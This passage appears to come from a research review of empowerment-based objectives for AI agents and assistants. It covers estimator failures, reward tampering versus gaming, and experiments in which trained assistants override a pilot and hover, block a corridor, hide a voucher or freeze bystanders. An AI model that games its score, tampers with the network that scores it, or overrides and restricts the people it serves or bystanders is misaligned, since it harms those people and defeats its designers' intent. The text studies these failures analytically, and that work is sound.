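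If the average is over real outcomes, an imperfect decoder can only make the score too low, but an underestimate can still mislead a policy. Suppose a workshop offers 5 bits of control, but it is new to the decoder, which recovers only 1 bit. An agent using this estimate will prefer a familiar corner worth 1.58 bits. Training therefore favours behaviour that the decoder already handles well, as it did with the robots that learned to hold distinguishable poses.

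Other errors make the score too high. For example, a decoder can memorise its training data. If a screen of static never shows the same picture twice, the decoder can learn which action came before each picture, and the score can reach 2.32 bits even though the actions don't affect the screen. The bound holds for the average over all possible outcomes, so designers have to test the decoder on fresh data to detect this error.

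A learned dynamics model can also overstate how much control an agent has. If the model wrongly predicts that a painted door will open, the bound on empowerment is valid only in the world the model predicts. An agent that seeks only to have more options may never discover the mistake, because it has no reason to try the door. Mohamed and Rezende avoided a dynamics model partly because accurate ones are hard to learn. But their method takes its final score from another network, trained to predict the maximised bound, and that network's prediction can be too high or too low.

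Choosing the highest estimate makes such errors worse. In one of Mohamed and Rezende's mazes, the agent compared the expected empowerment after each of nine possible actions and chose the action with the highest value. If all nine are really worth 2 bits, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the highest estimate will be about 0.45 bits too high on average. The policy therefore favours actions whose empowerment is overestimated, as also happens with learned reward models.

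An estimator may measure the wrong quantity. Contrastive estimators learn by comparing real pairs of actions and outcomes with mismatched ones. Belikov warns that if the mismatched outcomes come from other starting states, the estimate also includes how well the starting state predicts the outcome. A robot locked in one of 16 equally common rooms could earn 4 bits just for staying there.

Belikov describes another failure, which can occur even when the decoder works correctly. A dealer turns over ten cards and leaves them on the table, and a robot waves left at each red card and right at each black one. Anyone who sees the cards afterwards can work out every wave, so the mutual information between the waves and the final state is 10 bits, although the waves changed nothing. The original definition gives zero because it fixes the action sequence in advance. Belikov also describes a correction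 for robots that choose actions in response to what they observe. It gives no credit for copying the cards, but the corrected score isn't a mutual information and can be negative.

### How large a score samples can guarantee

A policy would find it harder to exploit an estimate that came with a guarantee that the true value was at least as high, whatever the environment was like. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that any such guarantee is limited. Take a method whose lower bound is correct with a probability of at least 99% for every possible distribution. Given N independent samples, where N is at least 50, it will report no more than

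2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the limit for a million samples is about 47 bits. For a method that knows the joint distribution of the two variables but can only sample each variable separately, the limit is ln N, or about 20 bits for a million samples.

The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If a million samples contain no repeats, there might be infinitely many possible outcomes or only about a million squared, and we can't tell which from the samples. A method that must be right in both cases can't guarantee more than the smaller number, which is about 40 bits. To guarantee the 500 bits from the echoed line, it would need around 10⁷⁴ samples.

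This limit does not apply to every empowerment estimator. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* that a method can avoid the limit if it knows the distribution of one of the variables. An agent estimating its own empowerment knows the distribution of its actions because it sets their probabilities, and Mohamed and Rezende's bound needs only this. An assistant estimating a real person's effective empowerment is at a disadvantage because it doesn't know how likely the person was to take each action.

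Contrastive estimators, which have a network pick the correct action or skill from K candidates, are also limited. The standard estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits, which is 10 bits for 1,024 candidates, so states above that limit look equally good even if their empowerment differs greatly. Brekelmans and colleagues show that adding such a comparison to a bound like Mohamed and Rezende's improves it by at most log₂ K bits.

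McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This method can produce large estimates, but they are neither lower nor upper bounds on the true value. Errors in both directions may be acceptable if the estimate is only used as a measurement, but training a policy to maximise it rewards behaviour that causes overestimates.

### What newer estimators improved

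*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the decoder with a simplified model of the environment. Where necessary, neural networks first re-encode the actions and observations so that the outcome is approximately a linear function of the actions plus normally distributed noise. The capacity of such a channel has a standard formula. The method, Latent-GCE, balanced a simulated pendulum upright, where empowerment is highest, more consistently than two earlier methods. With images as input, Latent-GCE gave the upright position a high score, but Mohamed and Rezende's estimator did not. Latent-GCE also kept a simulated one-legged hopper standing.

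These tasks suit empowerment because the position with the most control is also the one the designers want. The formula is exact only for the learned channel, so if the model overestimates the effect of actions, the empowerment estimate will also be too high.

Ji and colleagues tested both earlier estimators on harder problems in October 2026. Their own method, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), is the one that gathered resources and built shelters in Crafter. In three continuous simulations, they compared where the empowerment-maximising policies ended up.

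| Task | What the agent's empowerment covers | SEE | Earlier estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | All 42 variables, including its joints and a ball | Goes to the centre of the arena | Barely move |
| AntSoccer, the same robot | The ball's position | Goes to the ball | Do not reliably approach the ball |
| BuilderBench, a gripper | The positions of three cubes | Stays beside the cubes | Disturb the cubes but do not stay close |

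When the Latent-GCE agent did reach the ball in AntSoccer, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the agent should have less control over it. Ji and colleagues ran SEE and Latent-GCE only five times each, and Mohamed and Rezende's method only three times.

One of SEE's improvements is to try out the options it has collected. During training, the first policy moves to a promising state, and the skill policy then acts from there. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the first no longer consistently reached the centre of the arena or the cubes. Testing options this way can correct some cases where the agent imagines control it doesn't have, as with the painted door.

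Making the decoder less flexible also helped. SEE counts skills as different only if they move a learned description of the state in different directions. With a more flexible decoder, training became less stable and the behaviour got worse, because the policies overfitted to small quirks in the decoder. Even with the restricted decoder, one version of SEE failed when empowerment covered all 42 variables, because the decoder and the policies overfitted to tiny movements, which produced high mutual information without meaningful behaviour.

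Ji and colleagues could detect this because they also measured distances to the ball, the cubes and the centre of the arena. They also chose which variables counted, partly to stop agents from raising their scores with controllable but meaningless changes. Those choices relied on knowing what a good result looks like. SEE makes empowerment practical in larger environments, but its success doesn't show that an agent could safely maximise the estimate without such knowledge.

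### Which failures are reward tampering

Reprogramming the delusion box is reward tampering, because the agent changes the sensors that produce its score. Agents without a reward signal can do this too, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker and predictor did. An empowerment maximiser would be tampering in the same way if it edited its decoder, its dynamics model or the list of variables that count towards its score.

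The television, the notebook and the echo command are ordinary gaming, since the agent leaves the measuring equipment alone and exploits what it measures. A policy that finds a decoder's existing errors is also gaming. Using a mirror can be either gaming or tampering. By Everitt and colleagues' proposed standard, walking up to a mirror on the wall is gaming if the designers intended the robot to move around freely. Fixing a mirror in front of its own camera would be tampering if they did not intend it to alter its view that way. Crediting an agent with cryptocurrency it can't unlock is a mistake in the calculation, which a policy may or may not exploit.

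Training a decoder on the agent's experience is a borderline case of tampering, because the agent's behaviour supplies the training data for the network that scores it. Designers intend some of this influence, since the decoder has to learn what the agent can do. But a policy that planned far enough ahead could choose its behaviour so that the decoder gives it higher scores later. That would be tampering, and secure software alone would not prevent it, because the agent would only have to act in the world and let training continue.

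## Assistants trained to increase a person's empowerment

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in most settings, so researchers train assistants on simpler scores that should rise and fall with it. Four projects have tested such assistants, in environments ranging from grid puzzles and a spacecraft game to a simulated kitchen and a code editor. Researchers reported that the assistants helped in all four projects, but in two of them, some settings produced an assistant that stopped the person or agent it served from finishing a task.

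### Scoring the spread of outcomes

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a bonus for human empowerment to an ordinary reward:

R = R₀ + c × E

R₀ is the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as a penalty for collisions. E is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is a weight that the designers choose. In continuous settings, Du and colleagues replaced E with a quantity that takes less computation. They simulated several futures from the current state, using random actions, and used the variance of the end states as the bonus.

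Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose a wheelchair user could end up at either of two places 10 metres apart, with equal probability. The choice is worth 1 bit, and the variance is 25 square metres. With eleven equally likely places spaced a metre apart over the same distance, the choice is worth 3.46 bits, but the variance is only 10 square metres.

Noise also raises the variance. On firm ground, a wheelchair that moves one metre left or right, as its user directs, has a variance of 1 and gives 1 bit of control. On ice, it might slide to a random spot up to five metres to either side, whichever way the user steers. The variance is then 8.3, although the user has no control. In the published reviews of *AvE* (2020), one reviewer illustrated this problem with a wheelchair user crossing a street. A pedestrian crossing almost always gets the user to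 the other side, whereas jaywalking has many possible outcomes, so the bonus might favour jaywalking. Du and colleagues acknowledge that noise that varies between states can make their measure misleading.

Du and colleagues first tested the approach on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. They compared this assistant with one that used goal inference, which estimates a person's goal from their actions. They ran 100 trials with random goals. The average number of steps, in brackets, excludes failed trials.

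| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment, from 1,000 sampled futures | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
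| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked best when its short list of candidates included the right goal. When the list didn't include it, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the trial ran out of time. An assistant trying to raise the person's empowerment would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

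The grid is a favourable test for empowerment. Another reviewer of *AvE* noted that in both of the paper's test environments, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal.

### A copilot that hovered

The other test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Du and colleagues trained a copilot that received the player's commands and selected which ones to send to the craft. The copilot earned reward for successful landings. Its input included the player's last 20 commands but not the location of the flags. One version also earned the variance bonus, calculated from ten random futures at each state.

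With simulated players, the bonus helped in most cases. A player that chose the wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of its games when playing alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the bonus. For a player that kept repeating its previous action, the bonus made almost no difference (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it).

Twenty people played 50 games with each copilot. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained with the bonus. Training with the bonus had led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, a strategy that designers often have to program by hand. Participants agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the game easier. They also rated their own control higher with it, at an average of 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected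 for the number of questions. Participants' comments suggested that the craft was more stable but that they had less control of the side thrusters.

These results depended on the weight c. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated players, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which prevented landing. A reviewer of *AvE* explained that the formula encourages this because more of the random futures end at the landing site as the craft gets closer to it, so the variance falls as the player succeeds.

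The same reviewer pointed out that the copilot was also rewarded for landing and could infer the landing site from the player's commands. The study is therefore good evidence that an empowerment bonus can improve a task reward, but it does not support removing the task reward.

### Opening doors and blocking corridors

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn by observation, without a simulator. They trained a helper to maximise the choices of another agent, the leader, whose goal it did not know. They measured choice in three ways:

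- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three depend on how the leader actually behaves. If the environment is deterministic, entropic choice equals effective empowerment. In a stochastic environment, entropic choice also counts noise, because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty outside the leader's control.

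Immediate choice also rewards indecision. A leader that picks among five moves with equal probability scores 2.32 bits. If it instead heads for an apple with probability 0.9 and makes each of the other four moves with probability 0.025, it scores 0.67 bits, even though the same five moves are still available.

In one experiment on a small grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper stood on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps. When it looked only a short way ahead and gave later steps little weight, it did nothing useful, and the leader didn't reach the apple.

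In another experiment, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, so the leader needed only a clear path. With a short horizon and a high weight on later steps, the helper blocked the entrance to the corridor, because the leader had fewer choices inside it than in the open. With the weight still high but a horizon of 12 steps, which covered the whole grid, the helper stayed out of the way.

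Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' software on both grids, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor clear only at 1 or 2, so only a two-step horizon worked on both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the score mixed the helper's empowerment with the leader's. A helper rewarded when the leader got the apple succeeded on both grids.

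Results were better in harder games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and a helper trained on immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on choice shielded the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the choice objective giving feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it. In a test without movement, a helper handed out resources to two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get something they wanted about 34% of the time when the helper assigned resources at random, and about 8% of the time whether it maximised their choices or was trained on their rewards.

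The leaders in these experiments were software agents, so Franzmeyer and colleagues could calculate immediate choice directly from the leader's policy in the apple-collecting game and in tag. An assistant helping a person would have to estimate immediate choice from the person's behaviour.

### Comparing the future with and without the person's action

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimated effective empowerment itself, so noise doesn't count as control. Its objective is the mutual information between the person's current action and a state a random number of steps later, summed over time, with later actions weighted less.

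They use contrastive training to estimate how likely each later state is, once with the person's action taken into account and once without it. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two estimates:

log [ P(later state | state, both agents' actions) ÷ P(later state | state, assistant's action) ]

Suppose someone steps left, which doubles the probability that they will later be in the left-hand room, from 0.4 to 0.8. If they end up there, the assistant's reward for that step is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Reinforcement learning then leads the assistant to situations where it expects such rewards to be high. A version that considered only the immediate reward did far worse.

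Myers and colleagues made Du and colleagues' grid harder by adding blocks. With two blocks, the methods performed about equally. With more blocks, Myers and colleagues' assistant earned much more reward, while the variance method did worse than random actions. Their other test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

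| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the partner's reward | Variance of end states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Cramped Room, the variance method did far worse than a random assistant, so a poor stand-in for empowerment can do harm. Myers and colleagues' assistant behaved more like a follower. In one Coordination Ring episode, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then added an onion to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the partner's action, but finishing the fuller pot might have produced a meal sooner.

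### What the guarantee assumes

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and what people want. For a sufficiently long horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the empowerment objective, in nats. J is the person's average reward across the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. If β is 10 and E is 1 nat, the average reward is at least 0.27. Raising E raises this minimum, but the actual reward could still fall towards it.

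The theorem is consistent with the switchboard and swapped-button examples, where a person had plenty of information-theoretic control but never attained a goal, because its assumptions exclude both. It assumes the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so arrangements of the seven useless switches matter as much as getting into a room. It also assumes the person responds sensibly to what the assistant actually does, and so would adapt to swapped buttons.

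Another assumption is that the person can eventually reach every state. The proof uses this to conclude that, over a long enough time, the person's current state doesn't affect where they end up. But in Lunar Lander, a craft that has landed doesn't take off again, and many important human choices can't be undone either. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the cases where keeping options open conflicts most with using them.

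Myers and colleagues also note that they did not test their method with real people, and that the assistant has to observe the person's actions, which may be hard in practice. They warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations could engage in reward hacking.

### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as someone types. The training data are finished programs, so nobody has to rate suggestions. The software picks a random point in a program and asks a language model how likely each following token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). It keeps the longest continuation for which

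−log₂ P(continuation) < η

where η is a threshold chosen by the designers. The assistant then trains to produce that continuation and stop.

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The joint probability of the first four is 0.83, and that of all five is 0.41. A threshold of 0.32 requires a probability of at least 0.80, so the training example ends after four tokens. Several continuations are plausible at the fifth token, and the assistant leaves that choice to the programmer.

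Exact empowerment would be useless here because a programmer can type any token at any point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one-step empowerment is always log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, whatever the assistant suggests.

The paper starts instead from the effective empowerment of a single token, which is the mutual information between that token and the text that follows. This can't exceed the token's entropy, so the method uses entropy as an upper bound. It estimates the entropy from the probability another model assigns to the one token that appears in the program. The two quantities are close because a typed token stays on the screen, where anyone can read it. Effective empowerment then amounts to the unpredictability of what the person types, so random typing would score highest.

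Training doesn't encourage random typing, because it never maximises the programmer's empowerment or measures their control before and after a suggestion. The method uses the score once, to select examples that the assistant learns to copy. This is very different from empowerment maximisation, and it leaves little opportunity for reward hacking because the assistant never searches for behaviour that scores well. The good results are therefore weak evidence about what an assistant would do if it did search.

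The training examples came from a language model, Gemma-3-27B, rather than people. Gemma made one attempt at each of 4,138 competitive programming questions, and the training set included its wrong answers. Gemma also simulated the programmer in tests on 554 other problems. With one of the assistant models, Llama-3.1-8B, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. The alternatives included assistants limited to 10 or 20 tokens per suggestion, so short suggestions alone don't explain the gain.

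In a double-blind study, eighteen people each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant had the new training. The other was the same language model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
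| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of the 18 participants (p = 0.015). The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. Participants accepted a higher share of the trained assistant's suggestions, but it made so many fewer that they accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21.

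*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the assistant as one that "completes the obvious and no more", but the version in the study could also suggest less obvious text. Its threshold of 4 accepted any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16, so a ten-token suggestion could qualify if its tokens had an average probability of about 76%.

Participants liked an assistant that interrupted them less, but that is weak evidence that it empowered them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. The coding study's main results don't include whether participants solved their problem or had more control over the finished program.

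### Options preserved but never used

Using one option usually requires a person to give up others, which lowers their empowerment score. This is why the copilot hovered and the helper blocked the corridor.

For example, a person might have a voucher they can exchange for any one of eight meals. They have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment over dinner before the exchange and 0 bits afterwards. An assistant that adds up this empowerment over 100 evenings scores 3 bits if the person uses the voucher after the first evening and 300 bits if they never use it. The assistant therefore has a reason to hide the voucher or to keep suggesting that a better evening will come.

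The assistant calculates each evening's score on the assumption that the owner could use the voucher soon. But it recalculates the score the next evening with a new horizon, so the time for using the voucher keeps moving into the future, and eating never adds to the score because only the ability to eat counts.

Effective empowerment avoids this version of the problem. If the owner never uses the voucher, their actions have no effect on dinner and the score is zero. The assistant scores when the owner chooses a meal, but it scores little while the owner carries out that choice, because their behaviour is then predictable. An assistant that counted effects only within the same day could cancel the order each night and return the voucher. If the owner kept choosing among the eight meals at random, the assistant would score 3 bits a day even though the owner went hungry.

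Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. A family with a child has fewer options for where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops families from having children. Myers and colleagues think this kind of conflict may be the main risk of maximising empowerment. It affects anyone who wants to take a job, keep a promise, finish a book or live in one town.

A task reward can outweigh the loss of options, but only if the designers set c, the weight on empowerment, correctly. Suppose hovering leaves a pilot nine places to go at each step, which is 3.17 bits of empowerment, and landing ends the game with a reward of 100. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, hovering for ever is worth 317 × c, so the copilot will hover if c exceeds about 0.32. If each step counts 99.9% as much, the limit falls to about 0.03, so valuing future steps more makes the copilot more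 likely to hover.

The coding assistant had no such incentive, because its training gave no reward for keeping a session going. The programmer using it could also finish at any time.

### How far ahead to look

Franzmeyer and colleagues' corridor example suggests a simple remedy: calculating choice over a longer horizon. In a corridor one cell wide, a person can step forward, step back or stay put, which gives 1.58 bits at one step. In the open, the figure is 2.32 bits. An assistant that looks only one step ahead gains 0.74 bits per step by keeping the person out of the corridor. Over a long horizon, the person can walk in and out again, so both positions score the same, and blocking the entrance only reduces the number of cells the person can reach.

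Lengthening the horizon works because the person can come back. Suppose instead that a one-way door leads from an area of 100 cells to a room of nine, where the person wants to live. At one step, the person's empowerment is 2.32 bits both in the middle of the room and in the open part of the larger area. Over a long horizon, someone outside can reach all 109 cells, or 6.77 bits, while someone in the room can reach only nine, or 3.17 bits. With the longer horizon, the assistant therefore has a reason to keep the person out of the room.

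No single horizon suits both cases. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and doesn't reflect how much the agent discounts later rewards. They also show that, under the original measure, two states can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one allows more control over the path. For example, one guest may switch between four rooms every night, while another must keep the first of the four they pick. Each can end up in any of the four rooms, so both have 2 bits of empowerment on arrival, however many nights the calculation covers.

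Researchers often choose the horizon by checking whether the behaviour looks right. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) reports informally choosing, for each experiment, the shortest horizon that achieved "the desired effect". Franzmeyer and colleagues identified good settings by whether the leader got its apple, and Du and colleagues chose their weight by counting landings. Both teams used the goal to tune assistants that weren't given it. Designers of a general assistant wouldn't have a list of its users' goals to tune against.

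Cannell would look much further ahead. When a commenter on his essay cited the hovering copilot, he replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. He argued that if the craft had limited fuel, a crash meant death, and the pilot could live for years after landing, the plan that maximised empowerment would be to land safely. This gives the copilot a reason to land before the fuel runs out, but not to land where the pilot wants, or to land today if there is fuel for a month.

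Cannell conceded that empowerment is a good guide only to the long-term part of what people want. An assistant that maximised only long-term empowerment would always save $100 rather than spend it on a nice meal. He thought many apparent exceptions exchange one kind of power for another. Dinner with friends, for instance, turns money into social ties, and a deep-sea trip gives a tourist a story to tell. But he accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real exception.

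Cannell expects the separate model of short-term wants to be much easier to build than one of long-term wants, but the assistant would still have to learn it from people. The assistant's designers would also have to decide how much weight to give a good meal relative to the power to buy one later. Du and colleagues faced the same kind of choice when they set c.

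## Effects on people the assistant is not trying to help

The assistants tested so far each had one person or agent to help, and anyone else present was an opponent. Homes, offices and hospitals also contain bystanders, people the assistant affects but is not trained to help. A score based only on the user's empowerment leaves out effects on bystanders, even if it measures the user's control perfectly.

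Sometimes everyone gains. If a robot opens a door for its user, other people can walk through it too. But some kinds of control can't be shared. Salge and Polani point out that if one agent fully controls something, such as the robot's position, nobody else has any control over it.

Partial control can also cause conflict, because the user's score treats other people's actions as noise. For a single quantity that two people influence, the model that Shah and colleagues use gives the user's empowerment as

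½ × log₂ [1 + U ÷ (N + B)] bits

U is the variance that the user's actions can produce, B is the variance that the bystander's actions add, and N is the variance of the sensor noise. If U is 15, N is 1 and B is 4, the user has 1 bit of empowerment. If the bystander stops acting, B falls to zero and the user has 2 bits. An assistant could therefore double the user's empowerment by immobilising a bystander who never meant to interfere.

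### Disempowerment relative to another assistant

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether assistants learn behaviour that disempowers people they are not trying to help. Claire Jie Zhang joined the team for a 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which added a formal definition, a theorem and a comparison with goal inference.

The definition starts from the bystander's effective empowerment, which Yang and colleagues add up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. They do so once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant, while the user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases. The disempowerment is the difference:

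D = J(reference) − J(trained)

Here J is the bystander's total. If D is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

The measured effect on a bystander depends on the reference behaviour with which the robot is compared. In the two-room building, an open door gives a bystander 1 extra bit of control over seven steps. If the door starts shut and the robot leaves it alone, the bystander has as much control as beside a robot that does nothing, but about half a bit less at each step than beside a robot whose random actions leave the door open half the time. Yang and colleagues used a random reference in their experiments, so "disempowered" there means having less control than beside a robot that acts at random.

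Older measures of side effects often check whether states are still reachable. Yang and colleagues wanted to capture a loss that such measures miss. If an assistant wheels a bystander into the kitchen every day at noon, whatever the bystander does, the kitchen is still reachable, but the bystander no longer has any control over whether they go there.

### When trade-offs add up to a loss

The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's, each by at least some fixed amount, compared with what the reference assistant would do. The bystander's minimum total loss from the extra trade-off actions that the trained assistant chooses is the number of those actions, with later ones counting for less, multiplied by the smallest loss that each one causes. If this total is larger than anything the bystander could gain from the rest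 of the assistant's behaviour, the bystander ends up with less empowerment overall.

For example, if 20 extra trade-off actions each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits in total. If the assistant's other actions restore at most 1.5 bits, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. The user's gain is not part of the sum, but it explains why training would favour trade-off actions. The theorem applies however the designers trained the assistant, so the problem is not specific to empowerment. It does not establish how often trained assistants choose trade-off actions, which takes experiments to find out.

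### How often bystanders lost control

Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated environments called Disempower-Grid. Each is a small grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Their points are independent, so they are not in competition. Both plan efficient routes to their goals.

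In some conditions the assistant has a body and can move the boxes next to it, while in others it has no body and can move any box on the grid. In some conditions it can also freeze a person in place for a while.

For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts of 5 × 5 cells for each of four conditions and measured empowerment over three steps. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

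| Condition | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% | No |
| 2 | 56% | 61% | No |
| 3 | 31% | 58% | Yes |
| 4 | 27% | 96% | Yes |

Neither empowerment maximisation nor goal inference gives any weight to the bystander. Disempowerment occurred in 27–56% of layouts under empowerment maximisation and 49–96% under goal inference, which the paper combines into its headline range of 27–96%. The 2025 version correctly warned that objectives which ignore people's goals can become misaligned when several people are present, but goal inference, which is built around the user's goal, did no better in any condition and much worse in two.

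The percentages shouldn't be read as rates for real buildings, because the program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot that is easy to block and puts boxes beside it. It then keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route. The user therefore needs help from the start, while the bystander has a clear path and more control to lose. The percentages also measure only how often bystanders lost control, not how much.

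The estimator is cruder than the definition. It tries each possible first action for a person, moves everyone at random for the rest of the three steps, and records where the person ends up. It can detect a box blocking a doorway, but not an assistant that watches the bystander and undoes whatever they do, because it replaces the assistant's learned behaviour with random moves. The experiments may therefore miss some of the disempowerment that the definition was meant to capture.

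### Blocked, trapped and frozen

Bystanders lost control when an assistant occupied their goal, built a bottleneck out of boxes, left them trapped or froze them.

In a hand-designed layout in the 2025 version, the assistant created a bottleneck by pushing a box aside and leaving it where it blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped out of the way without touching the box. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did, because the bystander's exit had no effect on its score.

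Limiting the assistant to pushing boxes, not pulling them, made it less helpful to the user, but it still took about as much control from the bystander.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the goals and a key that people had to collect first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box there. The harm therefore depended more on the shape of the space than on any clash between the two people's goals. But all 110 versions share one floor plan with a bottleneck, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

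In another layout from the 2025 version, the assistant could use the most direct method, freezing the bystander for four steps at a time. It was rewarded only for the user's empowerment, and it learned to freeze the bystander more often as training went on. The user's empowerment rose as the bystander's fell.

In the later comparison, assistants that inferred the user's goal froze bystanders more than assistants that maximised empowerment did. The widest gap in the table, 27% against 96%, comes from a condition that allowed freezing. One hypothesis is that an assistant pursuing a particular goal benefits from clearing the route to it, and a frozen bystander can't step into the way. An assistant that tries to keep every direction open to the user gains less from securing one route, and a bystander frozen nearby still occupies a cell the user could have entered. Inferring the goal more accurately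 would not remove the goal-inferring assistant's reason to freeze people.

Yang and colleagues deliberately fixed the simulated people's policies to isolate the effect of the assistant, so these people never change their behaviour in response to this treatment. A real bystander might complain or move the box, and a real user might tell the assistant to stop. But the bystander might instead give up and avoid the room, which would make the loss permanent.

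The evidence also comes entirely from movement around a grid. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a scheduling assistant could do similar harm by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the manager's colleagues can't find a time to meet. This is plausible because meeting rooms, like hallways, are limited.

### Adding bystanders to the objective

An obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried it on the 106 hallway layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. In about half of them, the bystander had on average 2.08% more empowerment than with a random assistant. In the rest, the difference was not significant.

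Joint empowerment significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's, compared with an assistant that served the user alone. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did significantly better than with a random assistant. The researchers add that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for its user may be better aligned with society as a whole, depending on whose interests it ought to serve.

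They credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which also uses a form of transfer empowerment, a measure of how far one agent's actions can influence another's. Transfer empowerment would be a poor safeguard for bystanders, because the user has a great deal of influence over someone who has to jump aside whenever the user moves.

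Joint empowerment requires a weight for each person. With one bystander, the objective is

J(user) + λ × J(bystander)

where λ is a number that the designers choose. Yang and colleagues tested λ = 1, which sounds neutral but does not guarantee that the bystander keeps any particular amount of control. Suppose an assistant can push a box left, which leaves the user with 4 bits and the bystander with 1, or right, which leaves them with 3 and 1.5. With equal weights the totals are 5 and 4.5, so the assistant pushes the box left. It pushes the box right only if λ is greater than 2.

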